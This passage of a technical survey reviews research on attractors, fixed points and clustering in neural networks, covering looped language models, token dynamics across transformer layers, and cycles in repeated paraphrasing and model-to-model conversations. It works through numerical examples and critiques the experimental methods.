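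A similar change occurred during training. An autoencoder for handwritten digits began with a single attractor, and the number grew until it levelled off along with the test error. Fumero and colleagues describe the early stage as memorisation because the similarity score was high. But a single attractor can't store more than one image, and a blurred average of many digits might also score highly, so the term may be misleading.

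### Probing weights and detecting unfamiliar images

The loop needs no data, so its attractors can reveal something about what a network has learned even when the training set isn't available. Fumero and colleagues ran the loop on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from 4,096 random codes and collected the attractors. They then rebuilt images from six datasets by combining a limited number of attractors, with lower errors than when they used the same number of random, mutually perpendicular codes. The attractors therefore contain information about images, but random codes are an easy baseline to beat. When decoded, the attractors looked like textures and geometric patterns, not recognisable objects.

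The path to an attractor can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. For ViT-MAE, Fumero and colleagues computed the attractors of 2,000 training images. They scored each new image by the average distance from the points on its path to the nearest of these attractors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of images from four other datasets.

A nearest-neighbour method wrongly accepted between 35% and 100% of images, and on two datasets it ranked images worse than chance. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together, is a stronger baseline and a more informative comparison. It wrongly accepted 31% of images from the iNaturalist dataset, against 30% for the new method. On two datasets of scenes, it wrongly accepted 82% and 88%, against 30% for the new method on both. Following the path seems to help, but how much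 depends on the dataset.

### Looped language models

A looped language model passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. Some also have layers before and after the loop that run once. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and observed that a token's state could settle at a fixed point, follow an orbit or keep drifting.

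In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared four looped models on 256 maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They ran each loop 128 times and measured how far the earlier states were from the last one.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Passes in training | Receives the input on every pass | Converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
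| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |

The distance to the last state is always zero at pass 128, the last pass, so what matters is how early it becomes small. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama (an ordinary model converted to a looped one), it became small within a few passes, while Ouro's state kept drifting.

Ouro's steps nevertheless became small, which shows why step size alone is a poor test of convergence. Suppose a state moves by 1/n on pass n, in the same direction each time. By pass 64 the steps are below 0.016, but the state still moves another 0.69 by pass 128 and never converges.

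Orbits and drifts were rare in the models that converge. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set and found that about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not reach a fixed point. A long system prompt describing the model's personality raised this share to 0.14%, while padding of the same length raised it to 0.05%. Blayney and colleagues counted a token as reaching a fixed point if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more to the final one. This threshold allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a small orbit would also count as a fixed point. They warn that the exact percentages depend on such settings, but orbits and drifts remained rare when they varied them.

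### A fixed point for every layer

Whether a converged loop has a fixed point or a cycle depends on what counts as a step. For example, suppose the first layer of a two-layer loop sends x to 0.5x + 1 and the second subtracts 0.5. A full pass then sends x to 0.5x + 0.5, which has an attractor at 1. Once the loop has converged, the state is 1.5 after the first layer and 1 after the second, so it is a fixed point if a step is a full pass and a two-step cycle if a step is a single layer.

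Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If X is a fixed point of the whole block and B₁ is its first layer, then B₁(X) is a fixed point of the same block started one layer later. The same argument applies to every other layer, so each has its own fixed point, and the state passes through them in order. They also prove that each layer's attention pattern, the weights it gives to earlier tokens, stops changing as the layer's input settles.

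If the states are sampled after each of the six layers of the retrofitted Llama, clustering could find six groups for a single token. These would be stages of one cycle, not alternative states that the model could settle into. Sampling only after complete passes through the layers avoids this confusion.

### Feeding the input back in

Three of the four models combine the original input with the current state at the start of every pass, a technique known as input injection. Following earlier work on Parcae, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

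x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

where e is the input and R contains the nonlinear part. If R were zero, the state would converge for every starting point only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, was below 1. Without injection, the residual stream simply carries the state forward, so A is the identity and its spectral radius is exactly 1. Displacements then persist unless R removes them.

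With injection, a learned matrix mixes the state with the input, and A is the part of that matrix that multiplies the state. Blayney and colleagues show that common ways of choosing the initial weights give A a spectral radius below 1 in high dimensions, for example about 0.82 with Xavier initialisation. They measured spectral radii of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models after training, and 0.24 in Huginn. With a spectral radius of 0.48, the linear part alone would eventually shrink a displacement by about half on every pass.

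These values are not enough to establish convergence. Blayney and colleagues caution that the analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the residual stream and the equation omits this normalisation. Even in the retrofitted models, R also contributes to the Jacobian. For example, in one dimension, if A is 0.5 and R has a slope of 0.7, the total slope is 1.2 and displacements grow. The measured convergence is therefore stronger evidence than the spectral radii.

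Experiments on untrained models help separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights and varied the arrangement of normalisation. None of the models was stable without injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but the arrangement used in Ouro remained unstable, so Ouro's drift may have more than one cause.

They also trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, replacing A with a single number, ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions stayed about as good when it ran for many more passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. Since the models otherwise had almost the same design and training, this is good evidence that stability helps a model keep predicting well when it runs for more passes than it did in training.

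### When only the direction converges

Cosine similarity can make a drifting state look as if it has converged. Suppose a state starts at (0, 5) and moves by (1, 0) on every pass. Its cosine similarity to the state at pass 128 is 0.04 at the start, 0.91 after 10 passes and 0.9999 after 100. A plot of these values would look like convergence to a fixed point, even though the state after 100 passes is still 28 units from its position at pass 128 and keeps moving at the same speed.

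Blayney and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between states approached 1 in their random models without input injection, even though the states had not converged. This happened when each layer normalised only the copy of the state that it read. The residual stream kept growing in length while each layer added a contribution of limited size, so later contributions changed its direction less. Plotting the length of the state, or the Euclidean distance between states, shows that the state is still changing.

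A stable direction can still matter for the model's behaviour, because the layers take a rescaled copy of the state as input. If the direction hardly changes, their outputs may hardly change either. But when the state vector is very long, anything the layers add changes its direction slowly, so the direction may be stable even if nothing would restore it after a perturbation.

Normalisation can also hide growth. Fumero and colleagues repeatedly fed the last layer's output back into the first layer of two ordinary language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2. Over 300 passes, the steps became smaller and the length of the state stayed bounded, which they regard as preliminary evidence of a well-behaved vector field. Blayney and colleagues point out that the loop included each model's final normalisation, which explains why the length stayed bounded. The shrinking steps are better evidence, although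 Ouro's steps also shrink.

### Convergence token by token

A prompt has one hidden state per token, and these states settle at different times. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's state changed on every pass through Huginn, and counted a token as converged once the change stayed below 2% for the rest of the run. Some tokens converged before others that came earlier in the text, and the correlation between a token's position and the number of passes it needed to converge was only 0.14. This is surprising because each token's state depends on the tokens before it, which may still be changing.

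The 2% threshold has the same weakness as any test based on step size, but Huang and colleagues also tested whether the path to the final state mattered. A language model stores vectors for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every pass. Huang and colleagues kept only the set from the last pass, so the model used these final vectors from its first pass on each new token. If the earlier tokens' states have reached fixed points and the new token's state also converges, this change should make little difference to the result.

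They report that Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K barely changes under this procedure, while Ouro's collapses. This agrees with the distances Blayney and colleagues measured and connects convergence to the model's answers.

Training strongly affects whether a looped model behaves this way. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five passes. When they computed the gradient through all five passes, running the model for 64 passes increased its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25%. Keeping only the last keys and values increased perplexity by 21%. When they computed the gradient through only the last two passes, the increases were at most 2% and 3%. A gradient through only the last two passes can't adjust the early part of the path, so training favours updates that work from whatever state the loop has reached.

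Some looped models run too briefly for long-term convergence to be relevant. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that applies each layer twice before moving on to the next. They describe it as the most powerful open-source looped model so far. Even if each repetition halved a displacement, a quarter of it would remain after two. Testing whether a layer would converge if it ran for longer might do little to explain how Loopie works.

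### Stored states and computed answers

The fixed points of a looped model depend on the prompt, unlike the memories in many other attractor networks. For example, the rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e has an attractor at 2e, so its position depends only on the current input e. If e is 1, every starting state converges to 2. If e then changes to −1, the state moves to within 0.004 of −2 in ten passes, and almost nothing remains of the earlier value.

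In the sentiment classifier, by contrast, the state stays where earlier words have moved it, even if the input is zero. An autoencoder's attractors don't depend on an outside input, so the weights must determine them. In both cases the same rule has many resting states, and the starting state or earlier input determines which one the network settles into. This allows an attractor network to store information.

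Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that Huginn-style models compute their fixed points from the prompt. They trained a second network to predict the final state directly from the input to the loop. With this prediction, the model needed only one pass through the loop per prompt. It ran up to 1.79 times as fast, and its average benchmark score was 1.0 to 4.5 points lower. The final state can therefore be approximated well without following the original path. This fits the view that the fixed point is an answer computed from the prompt, although the lower scores could come from errors in the prediction or from prompts with more than one possible final state.

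When fixed points can be computed directly, clustering isn't needed to find them, but it can help organise them, for example by merging near-duplicates. Fumero and colleagues counted two attractors as the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.99. Clustering the fixed points of many different prompts shows which prompts lead to similar final states, but the groups are not basins of attraction, because each prompt defines its own update rule.

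One could test whether a looped model has several attractors for the same prompt by running the loop from many random starting states and clustering the final states. Huginn suits this test because it already starts from a random state. If all the runs end at the same point, the prompt alone determines the result. If the final states form several tight groups, and states return to their own group after a small perturbation, the model has several attractors for that prompt, and the starting state determines which one the run reaches. Changing the prompt halfway through a run would then show whether the earlier prompt still affects the final state.

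## Do hidden states converge to attractors across a transformer's layers?

Hidden states in an ordinary transformer can cluster and converge as they pass through the layers, but they have no attractors in the strict sense because each layer applies a different map. True attractors are possible in ALBERT, a language model that applies one layer repeatedly, and in simplified mathematical models of attention, which usually keep the same weights at every step. The simplified models help explain why tokens cluster, but experiments on trained transformers only partly agree with them.

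### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a prompt as particles and the layers as steps in time. Attention gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on similar ones. Normalisation keeps every vector the same length, so the particles move on a sphere. Token i follows the rule

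dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j a_ij x_j)

where the attention weight a_ij is proportional to exp(β x_i·x_j), and each token's weights add up to 1. P_i removes the part of the average that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere. A larger β concentrates attention on the most similar tokens.

The model leaves out much of a real transformer. In real attention, the learned query and key matrices, Q and K, determine the weights, and the learned value matrix, V, transforms what each token passes on. Geshkovski and colleagues mostly set all three to the identity matrix at every layer. They also use a single attention head and no feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Every token can attend to every other, and *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) cites encoders, such as BERT, as the main motivation for this version. In GPT-style models, tokens attend only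 to themselves and earlier tokens.

In the simplified model, tokens can only attract each other. Geshkovski and colleagues define an interaction energy,

E = Σ exp(β x_i·x_j) / (2βn²)

where the sum runs over all pairs of the n tokens. They show that E never decreases and is largest when all the tokens are at one point. In three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually merge whatever the value of β. Before that, in simulations, they quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly. The clusters are therefore metastable sets. The attractor is the set of fully merged states, and it is continuous because the tokens can merge anywhere on the sphere.

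An example with two tokens shows why the time scales differ. With β = 9, tokens 20° apart come within 10° of each other in less than one unit of time. Tokens 90° apart take about 465 units, because each initially places only about 0.01% of its attention weight on the other. With β = 1, tokens 90° apart take only about 3 units, so long-lived clusters require sharply focused attention.

The theory of these clusters is incomplete. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) studies the limit of very many tokens. The tokens form equally spaced clusters in its simulations, but its mathematical argument assumes that they do.

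Geshkovski and colleagues also looked for clusters in a trained model, ALBERT-xlarge. They ran it on one paragraph from Wikipedia and found that more and more pairs of tokens became nearly identical over its 24 layers. Running it for 48 layers strengthened the effect. This agrees with the theory, but the test covered only one prompt and one model.

### Attention without an energy to climb

Trained weights generally don't meet the conditions for a rising energy. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) gives a theorem that every path on a sphere ends at rest if the weights are constant and QᵀK is symmetric and equal to V. Ordinary training doesn't force these matrices to be equal or symmetric.

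Without these conditions, tokens can merge and keep moving. For example, suppose three tokens lie on a circle and V sends (x, y) to (x − y, x + y), which has eigenvalues 1 ± i. By a result of Mireles James, merged tokens complete a circuit together every 2π units of time, and small differences between them shrink to about 0.2% of their size on each circuit. The merged tokens follow a limit cycle, but their cosine similarity stays at 1, so pairwise similarities can't show whether merged tokens have stopped moving. With other matrices, Mireles James found strong numerical evidence of chaos. In a system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 computed Lyapunov exponents were above 0.01.

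Clustering doesn't require a rising energy either. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so it turns towards the direction that V stretches most, or the opposite direction. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that all later tokens also end up in one of these two directions. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this, although this setting has no steadily rising energy. They require V to be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors and a positive largest eigenvalue, and they also restrict Q and K.

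The restriction on Q and K is essential. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, notes that the theorem shows only that a later token keeps returning close to one of the two directions, and disproves the general conjecture with a counterexample. In the counterexample, V multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token rests at (1, 0). A second token at (−0.8, 0.6) gives a third of its attention to the first and two thirds to itself, so it receives

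⅓ (8, 0) + ⅔ (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This points in the same direction as the token, so the token doesn't turn. Yi proves that nearby states return to this arrangement. In 38% of 20,000 simulations from random starting points, the second token ended away from both predicted directions. Another example has three tokens at rest, all at least 90° apart. With fixed weights, separate clusters can therefore be true attractors and never merge.

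If the weights change with depth, states can also gather where no single layer would hold them. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the rule

dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r)

For a fixed r between −1 and 1, the state moves away from r until it reaches −1 or 1. If r moves back and forth fast enough, the state can stay in between.

### GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

*Part 1*, the first post in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, tested the theory on trained models. The experiments used four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT, and applied ALBERT's layer up to 48 times. They also used GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights. The prompts were two unrelated sentences, a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, a letter from 1861, an academic text, an extract from the *Iliad*, Python code, a passage of Camus in French and mathematical LaTeX. Most were 300 to 512 tokens long. A long row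 of full stops served as a control.

At each layer, the experimenters measured the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also computed the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the token vectors span. They divided the singular values of the matrix of token vectors by their sum, then took the exponential of the resulting distribution's entropy. The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and n if n directions are equally important.

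| Model | Pairs above 0.9 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 passes | About 0 | Not given |
| ALBERT-base, extended runs | About 1 | 1.4 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1 by about layer 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 passes | Below 0.30 | Above 55 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.87 to 0.97 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 to 0.16 | 5 to 55 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | About 0.75 | Not given |

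(The ranks for trained ALBERT come from the Wikipedia prompt.)

Hidden states clustered more in the untrained models than in the trained ones. Random weights make ALBERT's attention nearly uniform, so every token receives almost the same average and the tokens quickly become alike. The experimenters conclude that the architecture collapses tokens by default and that training counteracts this. The comparison supports this conclusion for ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large, the only models they tested with random weights.

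A cosine similarity above 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that two tokens have merged. Suppose each of 450 tokens is the sum of a shared vector of length 4 and its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. Every pair of tokens then has a similarity of 0.94, even though their own vectors have a similarity of 0. This could easily happen in GPT-2, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates dominated its cosine similarities.

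The effective rank can help, because it would still be about 260 in this example. But the experimenters computed it from raw vectors, so it also depends on their lengths. If all 450 token vectors were perpendicular but one was 1,000 times as long as the others, the effective rank would be only about 12. GPT-2 Small's low effective rank could therefore come from a few tokens with massive activations. Subtracting the mean and rescaling the vectors before computing the rank would help show whether its tokens merge.

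### When the cluster counts fail

The experimenters also counted clusters using the eigengap of the graph Laplacian. On ALBERT-xlarge, this count stayed the same regardless of how the tokens behaved, which they attribute to a dominant zero eigenvalue. The eigengap rule returns one cluster when the largest gap comes right after the zero eigenvalue.

Choosing the number of clusters by the largest gap between eigenvalues can miss distinct groups when all the tokens are fairly similar. Suppose 450 tokens form ten equal groups, with edges of weight 1 inside groups and 0.5 between them. The normalised Laplacian has one eigenvalue of 0, nine of 0.91 and 440 of 1.004. The gap is 0.91 after the first eigenvalue and only 0.09 after the tenth, so the rule returns one cluster and would miss any merger between the ten groups. A narrower kernel would make the groups easier to detect.

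The experimenters therefore relied on HDBSCAN, which found groups in every model. They set the minimum cluster size to two to catch early mergers, but with this setting HDBSCAN can easily find clusters in data that has none. For example, if points are scattered at random on a plane, about 62% belong to a pair of mutual nearest neighbours. The number of clusters is hard to interpret without running HDBSCAN with the same setting on comparable data that has no groups.

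Clustering is unreliable once the tokens have nearly collapsed to a point. Rounding errors can then determine which tokens are closest, and a method that adapts to the scale of the data may find groups that reflect only these errors. Successive layers also look almost identical, which could be mistaken for stable clusters. The experimenters therefore discard some measures, including comparisons between layers, when the effective rank is below 2.

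This threshold could also discard real clusters. Two tight groups in exactly opposite directions lie on one line through the origin, so their effective rank is close to 1. Nguyen and colleagues predict this arrangement for causal attention. The share of similar pairs would distinguish two equal groups, where it would be about a half, from a full collapse, where it would be 1.

### Do the clusters persist?

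To see whether the clusters lasted, the experimenters compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each layer with the pattern in the next. They found long stretches of layers where the pattern changed little, separated by sharp changes. This is weak evidence of metastability, because even random updates would leave the pattern almost unchanged if they were small compared with the hidden state.

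*Part 1* also checked whether each token kept the same nearest neighbour from one layer to the next. Tokens often did during the stable stretches, and most of the lasting groups contained different tokens rather than repetitions of one. *Part 1* calls these groups "semantic", but the label only requires the tokens' text to differ, so it doesn't establish that their meanings are related.

Tracking individual clusters is more informative. The experimenters followed about 287 clusters through 48 passes of ALBERT-base over the Wikipedia prompt, matching those that shared the most tokens. The clusters lasted about 5 passes on average and 27 at most. In the theory, clusters disappear by merging, but there were only about 57 mergers, which could explain the end of about a fifth of the clusters. Some of the clusters may be noise, because ALBERT-base had collapsed after about 24 passes.

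The definition of a plateau is another weakness. The main analysis defines it using only the share of pairs above 0.9, which must vary by less than 10% of its mean over at least three layers. This share could stay constant while tokens moved between clusters. It also stays constant after a full collapse, so untrained ALBERT appears to have a very long plateau. The experimenters acknowledge this and don't report a ratio between the time clusters take to form and the time they last. As a stricter check, they looked for layers where at least two of six measures were stable.

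### Energy and attention in the trained models

The interaction energy rose overall but fell at one or more layers in every trained model, on every prompt and at every β tested. In untrained ALBERT it rose steadily at low β. *Part 1* concludes that trained models also push tokens apart, and that in ALBERT this keeps the clusters separate. A fall in energy means that some pairs of tokens moved apart. But the experiment didn't remove the repulsion to see whether the clusters would merge, so it hasn't been shown that repulsion keeps them separate. The falls in energy don't contradict the theorem, because trained weights don't meet its conditions.

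ALBERT-xlarge collapsed more slowly than ALBERT-base despite having more dimensions. The experimenters say this falsifies a theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues, but that theorem is about eventual clustering in three or more dimensions, not whether larger models collapse faster. The experimenters suggest that the spectral radius of V determines the speed instead. This is plausible, but they compared few models, which differ in many other ways.

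They also applied the graph Laplacian to attention. They rescaled each head's attention matrix until every row and column added up to 1, then computed the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, which is near zero if the tokens split into groups that hardly attend to each other. In GPT-2 it was about zero for every head, as if the tokens split into such groups in all of them.

GPT-2's causal mask guarantees this result. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is 1 followed by zeros. The first column must also add up to 1, so no other token can attend to the first. The same argument applies to each later token in turn, so every token attends only to itself. Untrained GPT-2 Large gave the same result, and the experimenters withdrew their conclusion about GPT-2. ALBERT has no causal mask, and its eigenvalue was about 0.97 with random weights. Some heads in trained ALBERT had low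 eigenvalues, so training probably taught them to separate groups of tokens.

### Newer models

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) studied eight larger and more recent models, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The effective rank of their hidden states grew over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stayed level over the next three fifths and fell over the last fifth, so the hidden states did not collapse steadily.

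The fall at the end seems related to producing the output. The last phase had about the same number of layers in Qwen2.5 models of different depths, and it grew only slightly with depth in OLMo2. Deeper models mainly had a longer middle phase. If the layers were like repeated steps towards an attractor, the states would more likely concentrate after a certain number of layers from the start.

### Perturbing the residual stream

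In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts followed the last token's state through Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 short texts from Wikipedia. They recorded the state before the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 states per text. The steps between these states became longer towards the end, so the path didn't slow down as it would on approaching a fixed point. The state's direction changed less and less, but this could be because the vectors also grew.

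Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change across layers. The curves made 10.7 turns on average, compared with almost none when they shuffled the layers, and they likened the curves to unstable periodic orbits. But any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in such a plot, because its value rises when the change is positive and falls when it is negative. A random walk of 64 points would make about 11 turns on average, if we measure each change as half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The turns are therefore not evidence of periodic orbits.

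The perturbation experiment is more relevant to attraction. Fernando and Guitchounts used PCA to find the plane that explained most of the variance and laid a grid of points over it, typically ten by ten. They replaced the model's state with each point in turn and followed the resulting path through the next 12 recorded positions, or about six layers. The paths moved back towards the undisturbed one after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after replacements at layer 0. The deviations were even larger after replacements at layer 31, but almost no layers remained in which the paths could return.

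The results for the middle layers suggest some self-correction, but they don't establish an attractor. The undisturbed path came from a single prompt, and the experimenters compared the paths in only two of 4,096 dimensions. Each replacement also set all the other dimensions to their average values, which erased most of what distinguished the prompt. If they replaced only the last token's state, attention could have restored it by copying information from the other tokens. Khona and Fiete warn about a similar case, in which one-way input corrects a disturbance without an attractor.

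Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes. They suggest adding noise or swapping states between prompts. Swapping in a state from a different cluster would be especially useful, as it could show whether the later layers return the hidden states to their original path or keep them on the new one.

### Basins defined by the output

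Nishikawa and colleagues define basins by the output. To find out when the output settles, they suppress attention from a chosen layer onwards and measure how much the prediction at each token changes. If it doesn't change, they say the state is in an invariance region. In a trained GPT-style model, the change was generally smaller the later the suppression began, and some tokens settled earlier than others. They suggest that attention mainly selects a basin and that the feed-forward layers then refine the state within it.

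But starting later also suppresses attention in fewer layers. In a 12-layer model, starting at layer 3 removes ten attention updates, while starting at layer 11 removes two. Later starts would probably have less effect even if attention were equally important throughout. Suppressing the same number of layers at different depths would be a fairer test.

A basin defined by the output can also exist without attraction. For example, if a network outputs only the sign of x, all positive states are in one basin, even in the non-attracting twin of the two-well map, where no state moves. This definition helps predict which changes to a hidden state will alter the output, but it doesn't show whether the layers would reverse those changes.

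### Attraction in ALBERT and contraction in ordinary transformers

ALBERT applies the same map at every layer, so we can test it for attractors as we would a looped language model. ALBERT-base collapses in long runs, which makes an attractor plausible. But any attractor may have little influence on the model's normal output, since hardly any pairs of tokens had merged after the usual 12 passes.

In an ordinary transformer, it is more accurate to say that layers contract differences between states than that states converge to attractors, since states can move closer together even if none stays fixed from layer to layer. We can measure contraction by running two similar prompts and comparing the distance between their states at an early layer and a later one. It is best to divide each distance by the length of the states at that layer, because the residual stream usually grows. If differences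 within each group of states shrink while the groups stay apart, we can describe the groups as coherent sets. "Coherent sets" would also be a safer description of the "concept attractors" that Chytas and Singh report.

A further test would be to mix the layer-10 states of two prompts from different groups in varying proportions and run the remaining layers on each mixture. If most mixtures end up close to one group or the other, with a sharp switch at some proportion, the layers have a boundary like the one between two basins. If the final states are still spread evenly between the groups, the layers have only carried the original clusters forward.

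## Does text generation settle into attractors?

Language models that repeatedly process their own output can settle into cycles or a recognisable style. There is much less evidence that a model settles into an attractor within a single answer. Experimental design could explain most of the findings in two of the main studies, on reasoning and on hallucination.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

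Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that when a language model paraphrases a sentence and then keeps paraphrasing the result, it tends to alternate between two versions. They ran eight models on 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In one case, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate began with "In this way" in rounds 7 and 9 and "In this manner" in round 8.

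They measured the pattern with the score

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))

where T_i is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, scaled so that 0 means identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83. A text that never changed would score 1, so τ alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. But successive versions differed much more than versions two rounds apart, which does indicate a cycle.

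The instruction to paraphrase helps explain the cycle, because it rules out a fixed point. Suppose a model ranks the possible wordings of a sentence as A, B, C and so on, and always returns the highest-ranked one that differs from its input. It will alternate between A and B forever. If it also has to avoid the version before its input, it will repeat A, B, C. Wang and colleagues found such a three-step cycle when they also showed the models the previous paraphrase.

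Switching randomly between four prompts or alternating between four models did not break the two-step cycle. It also persisted at higher temperatures, until the text became nonsense. Polishing and clarifying a text gave similar scores. Translating back and forth scored 0.87, but this alternation is trivial because the language changes every round.

Part of the regularity comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the paraphrases. They generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable, which made the loop nearly deterministic. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

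To disturb the loop, they edited 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions or deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. If they measured the texts after editing, the edits in two versions alone could lower the score by about 0.1, so the loop may have corrected more than these scores suggest. A single edit followed by several undisturbed rounds would show more clearly whether the text returns to its cycle.

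Starting from several human paraphrases of the same sentence would also help. If they all led to the same two versions, that would be good evidence of a basin of attraction. Sentences with different meanings presumably lead to different cycles, since paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning. The loop may therefore behave a little like a continuous attractor, in which changes of meaning persist while changes of wording fade.

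### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between two copies of Claude. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, interviewer Jake Eaton describes it as a feedback loop that sounds a lot like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. According to the forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, about 100% of open-ended conversations end this way.

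This consistent convergence suggests an attractor, but open-ended conversations between copies of one model may all begin in much the same way. Evidence of a wide basin would require convergence from very different starting points, such as an argument, a coding task or a conversation in another language.

The bliss state may also arise partly because the models can't end the conversation. In the transcript quoted in the forum post, the messages shrink to thanks, "Namaste" and descriptions of silence. These look like the end of a conversation, but a model that has to reply can only respond with another farewell. When Anthropic let Claude end conversations, it ended conversations with itself at turn 7 on average. If the bliss state usually takes longer than that to develop, many conversations would stop before reaching it.

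Training probably affects the state too. *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed less spiritual behaviour than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison comes from a general behavioural audit, so it is only indirect evidence about conversations between two copies of a model.

Interrupting a blissful conversation with an unrelated question would test whether it returns to the same state. Another test would be to give only the last message to two fresh copies of Claude. If they continued in the same style, that message would be enough to sustain it; otherwise, the style probably depended on the earlier text.

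### How a growing context can imitate stability

A model that processes the whole conversation at every turn can look stable even if nothing pulls it back after a disturbance. Suppose a text begins with one paragraph about music and one about sport, and each new paragraph copies the topic of a randomly chosen earlier one. After 100 paragraphs, a new one can change the share of paragraphs about music by only about one percentage point, so the text seems to have settled.

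But in this process, the share about music is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1 in the long run. If someone adds ten paragraphs about sport, the share about music falls and has no tendency to recover. The mix of topics changes slowly only because so much text has accumulated.

A growing context can also make a disturbance seem permanent. If someone inserts a long passage about sport, later paragraphs may stay on that topic because the passage is still in the model's context. The text has moved into another basin only if it would stay there with the passage removed.

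Text generation can look more stable than it is when successive measurements overlap. If researchers embed the last 4,000 characters after every step, and each step adds 600, successive measurements share 85% of their text, so the measured state changes slowly even if each new output is unrelated to the last. Embedding only the newest output avoids this problem, although the model may still be reading the earlier text.

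The most direct control is to delete the earlier text once the output seems to have settled and let the model continue from its latest output. For the DeepSeek V3 clusters, one could remove the original conversation and check whether later answers stay in the same group.

### Moving a loop and keeping it moved

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) studied five loops, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, and varied how much earlier text the model could read. Kaplanski embedded the text after each step, reduced the embeddings to ten principal components and grouped them into 12 clusters with k-means.

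Four criteria determine whether a loop counts as having an attractor:

- A classifier can predict the late cluster from the state just before the end, with at least 70% accuracy.
- The loop revisits states, or stays in one cluster, clearly more than comparison data such as the same run in shuffled order.
- At least two of three embedding models agree on whether the loop revisits states often, sometimes or rarely.
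- Separate runs stop spreading apart, or the loop alternates between two states, collapses to nearly one state, or returns to a cluster after leaving it.

A loop that meets all four has a "strong attractor", and one that meets three is "attractor-like". Under a stricter version, which requires the classifier to work on new families of prompts, the results were:

| Task | What the model reads next | Result |
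|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | All the text so far | 3 of 4 |
| Paraphrase | Only its latest output | 3 of 4 |
| Summarise and negate | Only its latest output | 3 of 4 |
| Curious user and helpful agent | The dialogue so far | Borderline |
| Explorer and expert | The dialogue so far | Fails |

The dialogue between a user and an agent passed the original version of the test, but the classifier was only 34% accurate on new prompt families. The dialogue between an explorer and an expert had 25 runs, compared with 1,350 for each of the first three loops.

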